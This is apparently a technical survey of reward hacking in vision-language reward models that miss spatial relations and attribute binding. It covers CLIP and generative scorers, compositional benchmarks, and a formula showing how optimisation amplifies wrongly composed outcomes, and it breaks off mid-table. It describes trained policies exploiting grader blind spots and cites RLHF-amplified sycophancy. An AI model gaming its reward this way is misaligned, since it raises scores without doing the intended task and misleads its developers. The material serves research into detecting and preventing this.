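# Reward hacking of vision-language reward models that miss relations and attribute binding

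## Vision-language models as rewards, and what it means to hack one

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text, and outputs a similarity score or more text. Researchers increasingly use these models to grade other AI systems during training. The model receives an instruction and a picture, or a video of a robot at work, and its output becomes a score for how well the two match. This score is called a vision-language reward. Reward hacking occurs when the system being trained raises the score by exploiting errors in the grading, without doing what its designer intended. One kind is an error of composition, in which the model can recognise every object in a scene but fail to identify which one is red or which one is on top.

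The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the behaviour of a policy (the system in training) and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. A robot's policy maps camera images to movements, and the algorithm maximises the expected sum of rewards over an attempt, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An image or video generator is itself the policy, and each finished picture or clip receives one reward. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes a KL penalty in its objective for image generators, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting behaviour.

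In a simulator, a programmer can often write a ground-truth reward, a score computed from what actually happened, such as the recorded positions of objects. Even there, relations between objects are awkward to code. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else, because random movement almost never produces a stack. So they added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it. In one version, the arm then flipped the brick over, because the code calculated the lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick. In another, it held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have cut off the lifting reward before the stacking reward arrived.

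Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, listed what a better definition of "red block on top of blue block" would need. The red block's bottom face has to be high off the floor, its top face has to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face has to line up with the top face of the blue block. Even this short phrase takes several geometric conditions to define, and a robot in a real kitchen has no simulator record to check them against.

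People can label the outcomes instead, but this is slow. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboReward* that real-world robotics has to choose between labeling every episode by hand and using brittle reward code that people tune by trial and error. A vision-language model could avoid both. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) specified a task for a simulated humanoid with the words "a humanoid robot kneeling" and used the model's score as the reward. They could change the task by changing the description. This approach is even more appealing for image generators, because the user's prompt already serves as the instruction and the picture is the only record of the outcome.

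### Three ways to get a score

Write $x$ for the image or video, $c$ for the instruction and $r(x,c)$ for the reward.

The simplest method compares two vectors. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) consists of an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption land close together in a shared space. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

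$$r(x,c) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(c)\|}$$

The model takes one image and one sentence and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Its encoders run separately, so it reduces the whole sentence to a single vector before comparing it with the image.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned this similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They set the instruction against a list of other goals $c'$ and computed the share that the instruction wins,

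$$p = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(c')/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the best match dominates. The policy earns 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their list held other tasks from the same environment. Such a list tests composition only if it happens to contain a rearranged version of the instruction.

Developers can also train the model further so that it outputs a judgement directly. They attach a head, a small extra network that reads the model's internal state and produces a number. For images, the training data usually consist of human choices between two pictures made from the same prompt, and the head learns scores that predict those choices under the Bradley-Terry formula:

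$$P(x_w \text{ preferred to } x_l) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The input is again an image and a prompt. The output has no fixed scale, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another image's score. ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series, all widely used to train image generators, were trained on human preferences of this kind.

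Robot versions tend to predict progress or success. The model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robometer* takes an instruction and a video and outputs, for each frame, a probability that the task has succeeded and an estimate of how far along it is. Given two videos, it also outputs which one completes the task better. The progress head spreads its estimate over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average of the bin centres $z_i$, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

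$$\hat p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{10} z_i\,\hat p_{t,i}$$

In an expert demonstration of $T$ frames, the training target for frame $t$ is $t/T$. RoboReward uses a coarser rubric, with one score from 1 to 5 for a whole episode. Lee and colleagues chose this rubric after simulated trials in which policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the ground truth, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse. Partial credit evidently helps, but it also makes the reward depend on how the model measures progress, and towards which object.

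The remaining method puts a question to the model and reads off how probable "yes" is as the next word. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, used the template "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." With $q(c)$ for the prompt in that form, the reward is

$$r(x,c) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x, q(c))$$

This takes an image and a question, yields a number between 0 and 1, and needs no reward training at all. Picture and sentence also pass through the network together, so the model can at least in principle check the words against the picture. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, built the robot equivalent. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, and the reward is the log-probability of "True", recomputed as the video gets longer:

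$$r_t = \log P(\text{"True"} \mid x_{1:t}, c)$$

These categories overlap in practice. In *RewardDance* (2025), Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance fine-tuned a model on comparisons, asked it whether one picture was better than another, and used its probability of "yes" as the reward for training image and video generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference reward with checklist rewards from a vision-language judge.

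### One scene and two ways to get it wrong

Swapping the colours in the instruction "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" gives "a blue cube on top of a red sphere", and swapping the objects' positions instead gives "a blue sphere on top of a red cube". All three descriptions use the same words, and all three scenes contain a cube, a sphere, something red, something blue and one thing on top of another.

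The colour swap breaks attribute binding, the assignment of each property to the right object. The position swap keeps every colour on the right object but breaks the relation, meaning how objects are connected in space, action or time. *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), a benchmark for image generators, puts the two in separate categories. This distinction is useful because a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

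The correct scene and either wrong one form a minimal pair, meaning two captions or scenes that differ only in how the same parts are combined. A reward model has a compositional blind spot if it fails to score such scenes differently. It produces a false positive when it gives a high reward to an outcome that does not fulfil the instruction, such as the blue cube on the red sphere.

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, made the minimal pair into a test. Each of their 400 examples has two photographs and two captions with the same words in a different order. One caption, for instance, puts a tree in a shopping cart, and its twin puts the cart in the tree. With $s(c,x)$ as the model's score, an example counts towards the image score only if

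$$s(c_0,x_0) > s(c_0,x_1) \quad\text{and}\quad s(c_1,x_1) > s(c_1,x_0)$$

so that each caption picks out its own picture. The text score runs the other way, from picture to caption, and the group score requires both.

The image score is closer to how a reward is used in training, where the instruction stays fixed and the images vary. Random guessing scores 25% and humans score 88.5%. Lin and colleagues reported 11.5% for CLIP, 12.5% for PickScore, 15.3% for ImageReward and 7.8% for HPSv2. A scorer can easily fall below chance, because it gets no credit for an example if it favours the same image under both captions.

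Those scorers are old now. In November 2026, Su and colleagues compared all three kinds of reward. This time each reward scored a right and a wrong caption for the same image, so chance is 50%. The pairs came from several benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, which has a subset where the wrong caption swaps attributes between objects, and WhatsUp, which tests the positions of objects.

| Reward | Winoground | Attributes exchanged (SugarCrepe) | Positions (WhatsUp) |
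|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 55.4% | 71.9% | 48.9% |
| HPSv3 (preference head) | 66.9% | 72.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (probability of "Yes") | 83.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% |

HPSv3 is built from the Qwen model in the bottom row, so preference training made composition worse. The size of the blind spot therefore varies between vision-language models, depending on how the score is extracted and what the model is trained on. Winoground is also a slightly imprecise test, because some of its examples depend on idioms or drawings, and a model can miss those without failing at binding or relations.

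### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable in theory, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given training run hacks it.

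Experimenters need a threshold for deciding when hacking has occurred. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the base policy, and counts it as hacking if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Image generators have no true reward to compute, so *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) relies on human judgment, and describes hacking as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. A rising score with no change in the true outcome also counts as hacking, because training has improved only the score.

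A single measure of the true outcome can still hide the damage. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with Robometer's success probability as the reward. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, so the run does not count as hacking under the base-policy threshold. But wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, rose by 10.9 points. Here that object was the upper drawer, a distractor (an object that could be mistaken for the right one). When the researchers trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. So the Robometer reward increased wrong-object failures even though true success also rose.

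To show that a policy has exploited a compositional blind spot, an experiment has to establish three things:

1. The reward fails on a minimal pair.
2. Training on that reward makes the wrongly composed outcome more frequent.
3. A measurement independent of the reward confirms the increase.

In the cube and sphere example, a reward model fails the minimal-pair test if it scores the colour-swapped tower about as high as the correct one, or higher. High overall accuracy doesn't rule out this failure, because most failed attempts never build a tower at all. A model can reject all of those and still give a high score to a tower with the wrong colours.

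A reward model's bad score on a benchmark does not prove that training will exploit the error. Baumli and colleagues logged the ground truth alongside their CLIP reward and found a systematic gap between the two, yet both kept rising for as long as they trained. To show that training exploits the error, the rate of swapped towers has to rise from its starting level. Ideally, it should also rise more than it does under a ground-truth reward, since image generators mix up colours and positions even when the reward doesn't favour it.

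Independence is the easiest condition to get wrong. The reward's own score cannot reveal the problem, and a second vision-language model may miss the same errors. Luo and colleagues labelled each outcome from the simulator's joint and contact states, which the reward model never receives. For images, human raters can judge the outcome, or an object detector can check which objects appear and where. But *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists detectors among commonly used rewards, and a detector that supplied the reward cannot also serve as the independent check.

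Much of the reward hacking reported in the literature involves visual artefacts and style rather than relations or attribute binding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists oversaturated colours, artificial textures and grid patterns among the effects in image generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* adds unrequested garbled text, and photorealism in response to prompts that ask for a cartoon. These exploits are real, and some are well documented. But an oversaturated image can still correctly show a red cube on a blue sphere, so a reward model that scores it too highly may have no trouble with composition.

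## Why vision-language models miss relations and attribute binding

CLIP's training strongly pushes a model to recognise what is in a picture, but does very little to make it work out how the parts fit together. Generative vision-language models, which answer in text, have much less trouble with composition. They still make some of these errors, and further training on the wrong kind of comparison can make the errors more common again.

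### Why recognising the parts is enough

CLIP learns by contrastive training. At each step the model receives a batch of $B$ pictures with their $B$ captions, and training pulls each picture's embedding towards its own caption and pushes it away from the rest. For picture $i$ the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f(x_i)\cdot g(c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(f(x_i)\cdot g(c_j)/\tau)}$$

and a matching term runs from each caption to the pictures. The loss approaches zero when the right caption scores far above the other $B-1$.

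The original CLIP used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, as Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Is CLIP ideal?*, so it had to choose among 32,768 captions for each image. Because these captions come from unrelated web pages, the alternatives for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere describe dogs, kitchens and football matches. A model that only detects a cube will nearly always choose correctly.

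For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, binding affects the training loss only if the batch also contains the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere". A model that ignores binding then scores the two captions equally, so it gives the right one a probability of at most 1/2 and has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on that picture. If this happened for one picture in 10,000 (an invented rate, and probably too high), learning to bind colours would lower the average loss by about 0.00007. The model can reduce the loss far more by learning to recognise a few more breeds of dog.

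*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the word "not". Web captions rarely include phrases like "a dog not on the grass", so training provides few examples of the contrast. The model can therefore reach a low loss with a bag-of-words strategy, which uses the words in a caption but ignores how they combine. Making the model bigger doesn't remove this incentive, and the problem also appears in the larger versions of CLIP and the closely related SigLIP.

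A toy example shows what this does to a reward. Suppose the text encoder gives each word a vector and adds the vectors up:

$$g(\text{red cube, blue sphere}) = v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{sphere}} = g(\text{blue cube, red sphere})$$

The order of addition doesn't change the sum, so the two captions have the same embedding and the same cosine similarity with every picture. Any other reward computed from that embedding is also the same for both captions, whether it comes from a softmax over a list of goals or from a trained head, because later steps can't recover a difference that the embedding lacks.

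The image encoder can fail in the same way, and this matters more for training a policy. If $f$ adds up the contents of a picture, the correct scene and the colour-swapped scene have the same $f(x)$ and earn the same reward, even if the text encoder binds attributes to objects perfectly.

Now replace the sum with a 2-by-2 table that has a row for each colour (red, blue) and a column for each shape (cube, sphere). The two scenes become

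$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

As vectors, the two tables are (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0), and their cosine similarity is 0. In both tables, every row and column sums to 1, and a bag of words keeps only these totals. Relations work the same way if the rows stand for the object on top and the columns for the object underneath, because "cube on sphere" and "sphere on cube" fill different cells.

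With 100 properties and 1,000 objects, the table of property-object pairs has 100,000 cells, while a bag of words needs 1,100 entries. A neural network can compress the table a great deal, but it will learn to store the pairs only if the training objective favors doing so.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, worked out which score this kind of training leads to. In their simplified world every caption has a topic $t$ and is either correct or incorrect, and a fraction $\eta$ of captions are correct whatever the picture. When the wrong captions in training come from other pictures, the best possible score is, up to a constant,

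$$s^*(x,t) = \log\frac{p_x(t)}{p(t)}$$

where $p_x(t)$ is how common the topic is for picture $x$ and $p(t)$ is how common it is overall. Correctness has dropped out, so an accurate and an inaccurate caption on the same topic score the same. If each wrong caption is instead an edited copy of the right one, the topic drops out and the score separates correct from incorrect by $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, or about 2.2 when 90% of the originals are correct.

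The result assumes that errors are equally common for every picture. On the real web, a caption about a blue cube mostly appears beside a picture of a blue cube, so there is a weak signal about binding. Li and colleagues' experiment agrees with the theory. They trained a reward model using only other pictures' captions as the wrong answers. It got 99% of such comparisons right, but scored lower on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between responses, than the same model had before reward training.

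### Tests that a blind model could pass

Winoground has only 400 examples. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a much larger test called ARO, for attributes, relations and order, which was built using simple rules. Each item pairs a picture with its true caption and with altered captions that swap two properties, reverse a relation or shuffle the words.

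Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on ARO in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. CLIP chose the right caption 63% of the time for both attributes and relations, where guessing gives 50%. Scores were closer to chance for positions. Kang and colleagues ran WhatsUp (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) as a choice among four options, where guessing gives 25%. CLIP scored 31.9% and SigLIP 26.0%.

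ARO had a serious flaw because its rules produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", which can be rejected without seeing the image. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with two models that never saw the images. One scored captions for plausibility and the other for grammar, and the caption with the higher score was taken as the model's answer. On 9 of the 10 tasks the researchers examined from ARO and two similar benchmarks, one of these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

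This trick does not work on Winoground's text score, because a scorer that uses only the text ranks the same caption higher for both photographs and so gets every example wrong.

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to close the loophole. They told ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were sensible and grammatical, and people removed any that were true of the picture. For a photo of a man swinging a racket while a group watches, the older rules produced "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches". In SugarCrepe's version, the group swings the racket while the man watches. The researchers then discarded examples until the two blind models favoured the right and the wrong caption equally often.

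SugarCrepe has 7,512 examples, but only 912, about 12%, swap two objects or two attributes. The rest add something to the caption or replace something in it, and a bag-of-words model can often detect these changes because the caption now mentions something that isn't in the picture. In Koishigarina and colleagues' tests, CLIP scored 80% on replacements, 73% on additions and 62% on swaps. A high overall score on SugarCrepe can therefore hide a poor score on swaps, the only category that consists of minimal pairs.

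### Whether one shared space can hold a binding

These tests measure the final comparison between picture and text, so they can't show where the failure occurs. The encoders may never record which colour goes with which shape, or the image and text encoders may record it in forms that don't match, so that the comparison loses it.

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the geometry. They consider an ideal version of CLIP, with every embedding scaled to length 1, and reason as follows:

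1. A picture of a car and a ball should be close to "car" and "ball" and far from everything else. The vector that does this best is the sum of the car vector and the ball vector, rescaled to length 1.
2. A red car should stay closer to a black car than to a ball. Its vector is therefore the car vector plus a small step towards "red".
3. If red is no more typical of cars than of balls, this step has the same size for both objects.
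4. The vector for a picture with both objects is then the same under either colouring.

In symbols, let $u$ be an image embedding, $w$ a text embedding, $\delta$ a small constant, and $p$ and $q$ the sizes of the steps towards red and black. Then

$$u(\text{red car, black ball}) = \frac{(1-\delta)\,u_{\text{car}} + p\,w_{\text{red}} + (1-\delta)\,u_{\text{ball}} + q\,w_{\text{black}}}{2} = u(\text{black car, red ball})$$

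This is the same sum as in the toy example, but Kang and colleagues derive it from the requirements for good object recognition. They make a similar argument for spatial relations. They conclude that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot produce a space with all the desired properties.

The proof's first step assumes more than object recognition needs. The vector for a picture of a car and a ball only has to be closer to "car" than to "bicycle", but the proof uses the one vector that maximises the total margin. Vectors near that one also meet the requirement, so the picture's vector could include a small extra component that records the binding. The proof therefore shows that a space optimised purely for recognising objects loses binding, but not that every useful space must.

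Koishigarina and colleagues examined what real CLIP embeddings contain, using scenes and captions with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. They froze both encoders and, for each kind of object, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts that object's colour from the embedding. They tested the probes on combinations absent from the training data. On CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn coloured shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing. But when CLIP had to choose between the true caption and the same caption with the colours swapped, it was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

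Linear probes can slightly overstate how well embeddings bind attributes to objects. As a check, the researchers trained encoders that were bags of words by design, and the probes still scored 66% on their image embeddings and 85% on their text embeddings. A score of 100% is much less impressive against a baseline of 85% than against one of 12%. However, a second experiment on images supports the main finding. The task was to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, where neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects in view, while comparing the same images with captions did no better than chance.

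The direct evidence for misalignment is that training a single matrix corrects most of the errors. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text embedding by a matrix $A$, making the score $f(x)\cdot A\,g(c)$, and trained only $A$, using colour-swapped captions as the wrong answers. Accuracy on new CLEVR combinations rose from 58% to 95%.

This contradicts Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projection cannot help. No matrix could tell swapped scenes apart if their embeddings were identical, so real CLIP embeddings evidently keep some of the binding that the idealised ones lose. But CLEVR scenes are very simple, and on ARO's attribute test, which uses real photographs, the same method only raised accuracy from 63% to 69%. Probe accuracy on image embeddings also fell to about 60% as the number of objects grew, while accuracy on text embeddings stayed above 80%. This is a concern for robot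 rewards because robots often work in scenes with many objects, such as kitchen counters.

Kang and colleagues' remedy replaces the single vector with one for every word and every image patch. They computed the cosine similarities between the word and patch vectors and trained a small network on the resulting grid. This scored 63.7% on WhatsUp, against 30.5% for the CLIP model it was built on, and 39.9% against 20.2% on a four-way binding test made from CLEVR. Keeping more detail helps, but 39.9% is still a poor result when guessing gives 25%.

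### What remains in generative models

A generative vision-language model also keeps many vectors per image and processes them together with the words of the question, which is probably one reason Qwen2.5-VL did so much better than CLIP on every test in the comparison by Su and colleagues. But LLaVA-1.5, which also has this design and uses CLIP as its image encoder, did poorly on the red-sphere search, a test that Campbell and colleagues devised in 2024 to study multimodal language models. A linear classifier could find the sphere from CLIP's embeddings, so LLaVA may have received the information it needed and failed to use it.

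Newer models are improving quickly. In a benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, a model has to find the mistake in a photo of assembled IKEA furniture. A typical mistake is a bracket facing the wrong way, so the task depends heavily on relations between parts. GPT-6 Astra was right about 80% of the time, up from 28% for the best model in November 2025, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, September 2026).

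*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Both depend on binding, since the model has to match the steam to particular mugs and each colour to a particular letter.

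The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and in repeated attempts they solved every family at least once. The average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered all its variants correctly every time. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were in visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses in current models.

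Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it, so the error rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary pictures. Visual perception also includes much more than binding and relations. But inconsistency matters for a vision-language reward even when average accuracy is high. Training a policy requires scoring a very large number of outcomes, many of them near-duplicates, and a judge that errs on one variant in a family will have to score that variant again.

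Fine-tuning can also narrow the ways a model can combine concepts it knows. In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) fine-tuned robot policies built on vision-language models and tested them on a real arm. Success fell from 67.5–73.3% to 40.7–52.0% when the instruction paired a familiar spatial idea with a familiar object in a new way, such as an upside-down white cup after training on an upside-down striped one. When the instruction needed no spatial reasoning, the arm succeeded in 82% to 89% of matched scenes, so it could usually perform the movement. These were policies, not reward models, but developers also fine-tune reward models on limited data, and HPSv3 scored lower on composition than the Qwen model it came from.

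### Training on altered captions

If ordinary batches contain too few rearranged captions, one remedy is to add some as hard negatives, which are wrong training examples that closely resemble right ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on captioned photographs and adding wrong captions, made by shuffling the nouns and adjectives of the true ones. In the results below, the ARO and SugarCrepe scores come from Koishigarina and colleagues, and the last two rows come from Kang and colleagues.

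| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 71% | 50% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 81% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe, exchanges | 62% | 75% | 50% |
| WhatsUp, positions | 31.9% | 33.2% | 25% |
| CLEVR, binding | 22.2% | 21.8% | 25% |

The table omits the largest gain, which was on ARO's word-order test, where accuracy went from 48% to 86% with one set of photographs. That test uses shuffled captions, which look a lot like NegCLIP's training data and can be rejected by a grammar checker. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the older benchmarks had hugely overestimated the benefit of hard negatives. The 13-point gain on SugarCrepe's exchanges is real, but it is about a third of the gain on word order. Accuracy barely improved on positions or coloured shapes, which the altered captions did not cover.

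Training with hard negatives can also make models worse. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on simple synthetic captions, and its accuracy on SugarCrepe's object exchanges fell from 60.2% to 50.0%, which is chance level. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* describes models that collapsed after fine-tuning on synthetic negations and began to match queries with unrelated images. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix leaves both encoders unchanged, but it still made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

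Li and colleagues extended the idea from encoders to general reward models. They froze Qwen3-VL, a generative model, and trained only a linear head on one of its middle layers. The head learned to score a real caption above a damaged copy, with no human preference labels. In one example, the damaged copy changes the red fence beside two brown horses to a blue one. The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, another benchmark of preferences between responses, while GPT-4o's published score is 65.8%.

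An edit must change a fact and nothing else, or the head learns some other difference between the captions. When Li and colleagues paired human captions with captions written by a model, the head learned to recognise human authorship. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and preferred captions that mentioned more objects missing from the picture. Even when edits change only facts, the choice of edits matters. Two heads trained on different subsets of the same edited captions scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3% in the five categories the researchers use for comparison), but differed by 6.4 points at spotting hallucinated content.

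Most of these edits do not test binding either. A bag-of-words model can reject "a blue fence" if nothing in the photo is blue. An edit tests binding only if the new word also describes something else in the scene, as when the fence and the horses swap colours. Li and colleagues' edits replace colour, number, size and spatial words, or rearrange and splice whole sentences, but they don't systematically swap properties between objects.

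Plain CLIP's scores barely change in response to the edits. Over 22,000 pairs, the median similarity between image and caption fell only from .303 to .294. This understates what CLIP can do, because it reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit lay beyond the cut-off and could not change the score. But only a quarter of all pairs lost .008 or more, so even among the edits that CLIP could read, fewer than half lowered the score by that much.

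The reward model for an image generator has to compare images made for the same prompt, and wrong images are harder to produce than wrong captions. Li and colleagues edited prompts and had the image generator Qwen-Image draw the original and edited versions from the same random seed. A small head trained on such pairs picked the right image 94.4% of the time when the edit replaced an object, such as a pizza with an apple, and 71.4% of the time when it changed a colour, number or size. Part of this gap may come from the generator, which does not always draw the requested change.

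Every scorer in the study ranked a caption above a copy edited to contain an error at least 93% of the time. But the heads trained on such edited captions were not good at choosing among real outputs. When they chose the best of 16 captions from one model, their choices contained about as many hallucinated objects as the model's default caption.

The researchers ran a similar trial with pictures. Qwen-Image drew 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, a scorer chose one, and an object detector checked the objects, their number, their colours and their relative positions. A random choice passed 76.5% of the time, and a perfect scorer would have reached 95.6%. The small head trained on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random. Heads trained on pictures from edited prompts did 2.5 points better than random, about the same as ordinary CLIP, which did 3.0 points better. A larger head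 trained on the generator's own successes and failures did best, at 5.4 points better than random. The same detector labelled those successes and failures and graded the final choices, so some of the gain may reflect the detector's biases.

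## How optimization turns a scoring error into behaviour

A benchmark can show that a reward model confuses two scenes, but not how often a policy will produce the wrong one after training. For one standard training objective, a short formula gives this frequency. The only facts it requires about each outcome are its score and how often the starting policy produces it.

### The reweighting formula

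Take a single instruction, and let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces $x$, which may be a picture or a robot's attempt at a task. The objective is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL distance is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))]$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to outcomes that $\pi_0$ rarely produces. $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized, so $1/\beta$ measures the strength of the optimization.

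Both terms fit inside one expectation:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator becomes a probability distribution, $\pi_\beta$, once we divide it by its total $Z$. The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta) + \beta\log Z$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL distance is never below zero, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi_\beta$:

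$$\pi_\beta(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Each outcome's new probability is its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that everything sums to 1.

If every success scores $r_S$ and every wrongly composed outcome scores $r_W$, the ratio of their shares changes by a simple factor:

$$\frac{p_\beta(W)}{p_\beta(S)} = \frac{p_0(W)}{p_0(S)}\,e^{(r_W-r_S)/\beta}$$

If a reward model is completely blind to a compositional error, $r_W = r_S$ and optimization leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose an image generator, asked for a red cube on a blue sphere, gets the picture right 40% of the time, swaps the colours 20% of the time and leaves out an object 40% of the time. Strong optimization against a reward that detects missing objects but not swapped colours will eliminate the incomplete pictures. The other two kinds keep their 2 to 1 ratio, so correct pictures rise to 67% and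 swapped ones to 33%. Swaps become more common even though they never score higher than correct pictures. Wang and colleagues describe reward models in general as compressing many different behaviours into the same score, and optimization preserves the proportions within such a group.

For outcomes with different scores, we can differentiate the log of an outcome's share. For outcome $k$,

$$\frac{d\log p_\beta(k)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r\mid k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]$$

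Under weak optimization, the optimized policy $\pi_\beta$ is close to the starting policy $\pi_0$, so an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean score under $\pi_0$.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. Luo and colleagues applied the condition to robots and tested it on a drawer task and a stacking task.

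Sometimes a policy can make an outcome more frequent only by making certain others less frequent. For example, a robot might stack a cube in a fixed share of its attempts and vary only which cube it picks. The formula holds within any subset of outcomes, so the relevant mean is the one over the outcomes that compete with one another. Here, the robot shifts toward the wrong cube only if picking it has a higher mean score than picking the right one.

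### A wrong outcome can grow without outscoring success

Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, acts on the wrong object in 10% and makes no progress in 80%. The reward is .65 for a success, .60 for a wrong-object failure and .15 for the rest. These numbers are invented, but .65 and .60 are close to the averages that Luo and colleagues measured for Robometer on the drawer task.

Success and the wrong-object failure both score far above the initial mean of .245. At $1/\beta = 2$ the weights are $0.1e^{1.3}$, $0.1e^{1.2}$ and $0.8e^{0.3}$, or about 0.367, 0.332 and 1.080. Dividing by their total gives 20.6% success, 18.7% wrong object and 60.7% no progress. Success has doubled and wrong-object failures have nearly doubled, while the share of attempts that make no progress has fallen.

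Now change one number and score the wrong object .70, slightly above success.

| | Start | $1/\beta=2$ | $1/\beta=8$ | $1/\beta=60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object scores .60: success | 10% | 20.6% | 55.0% | 95.3% |
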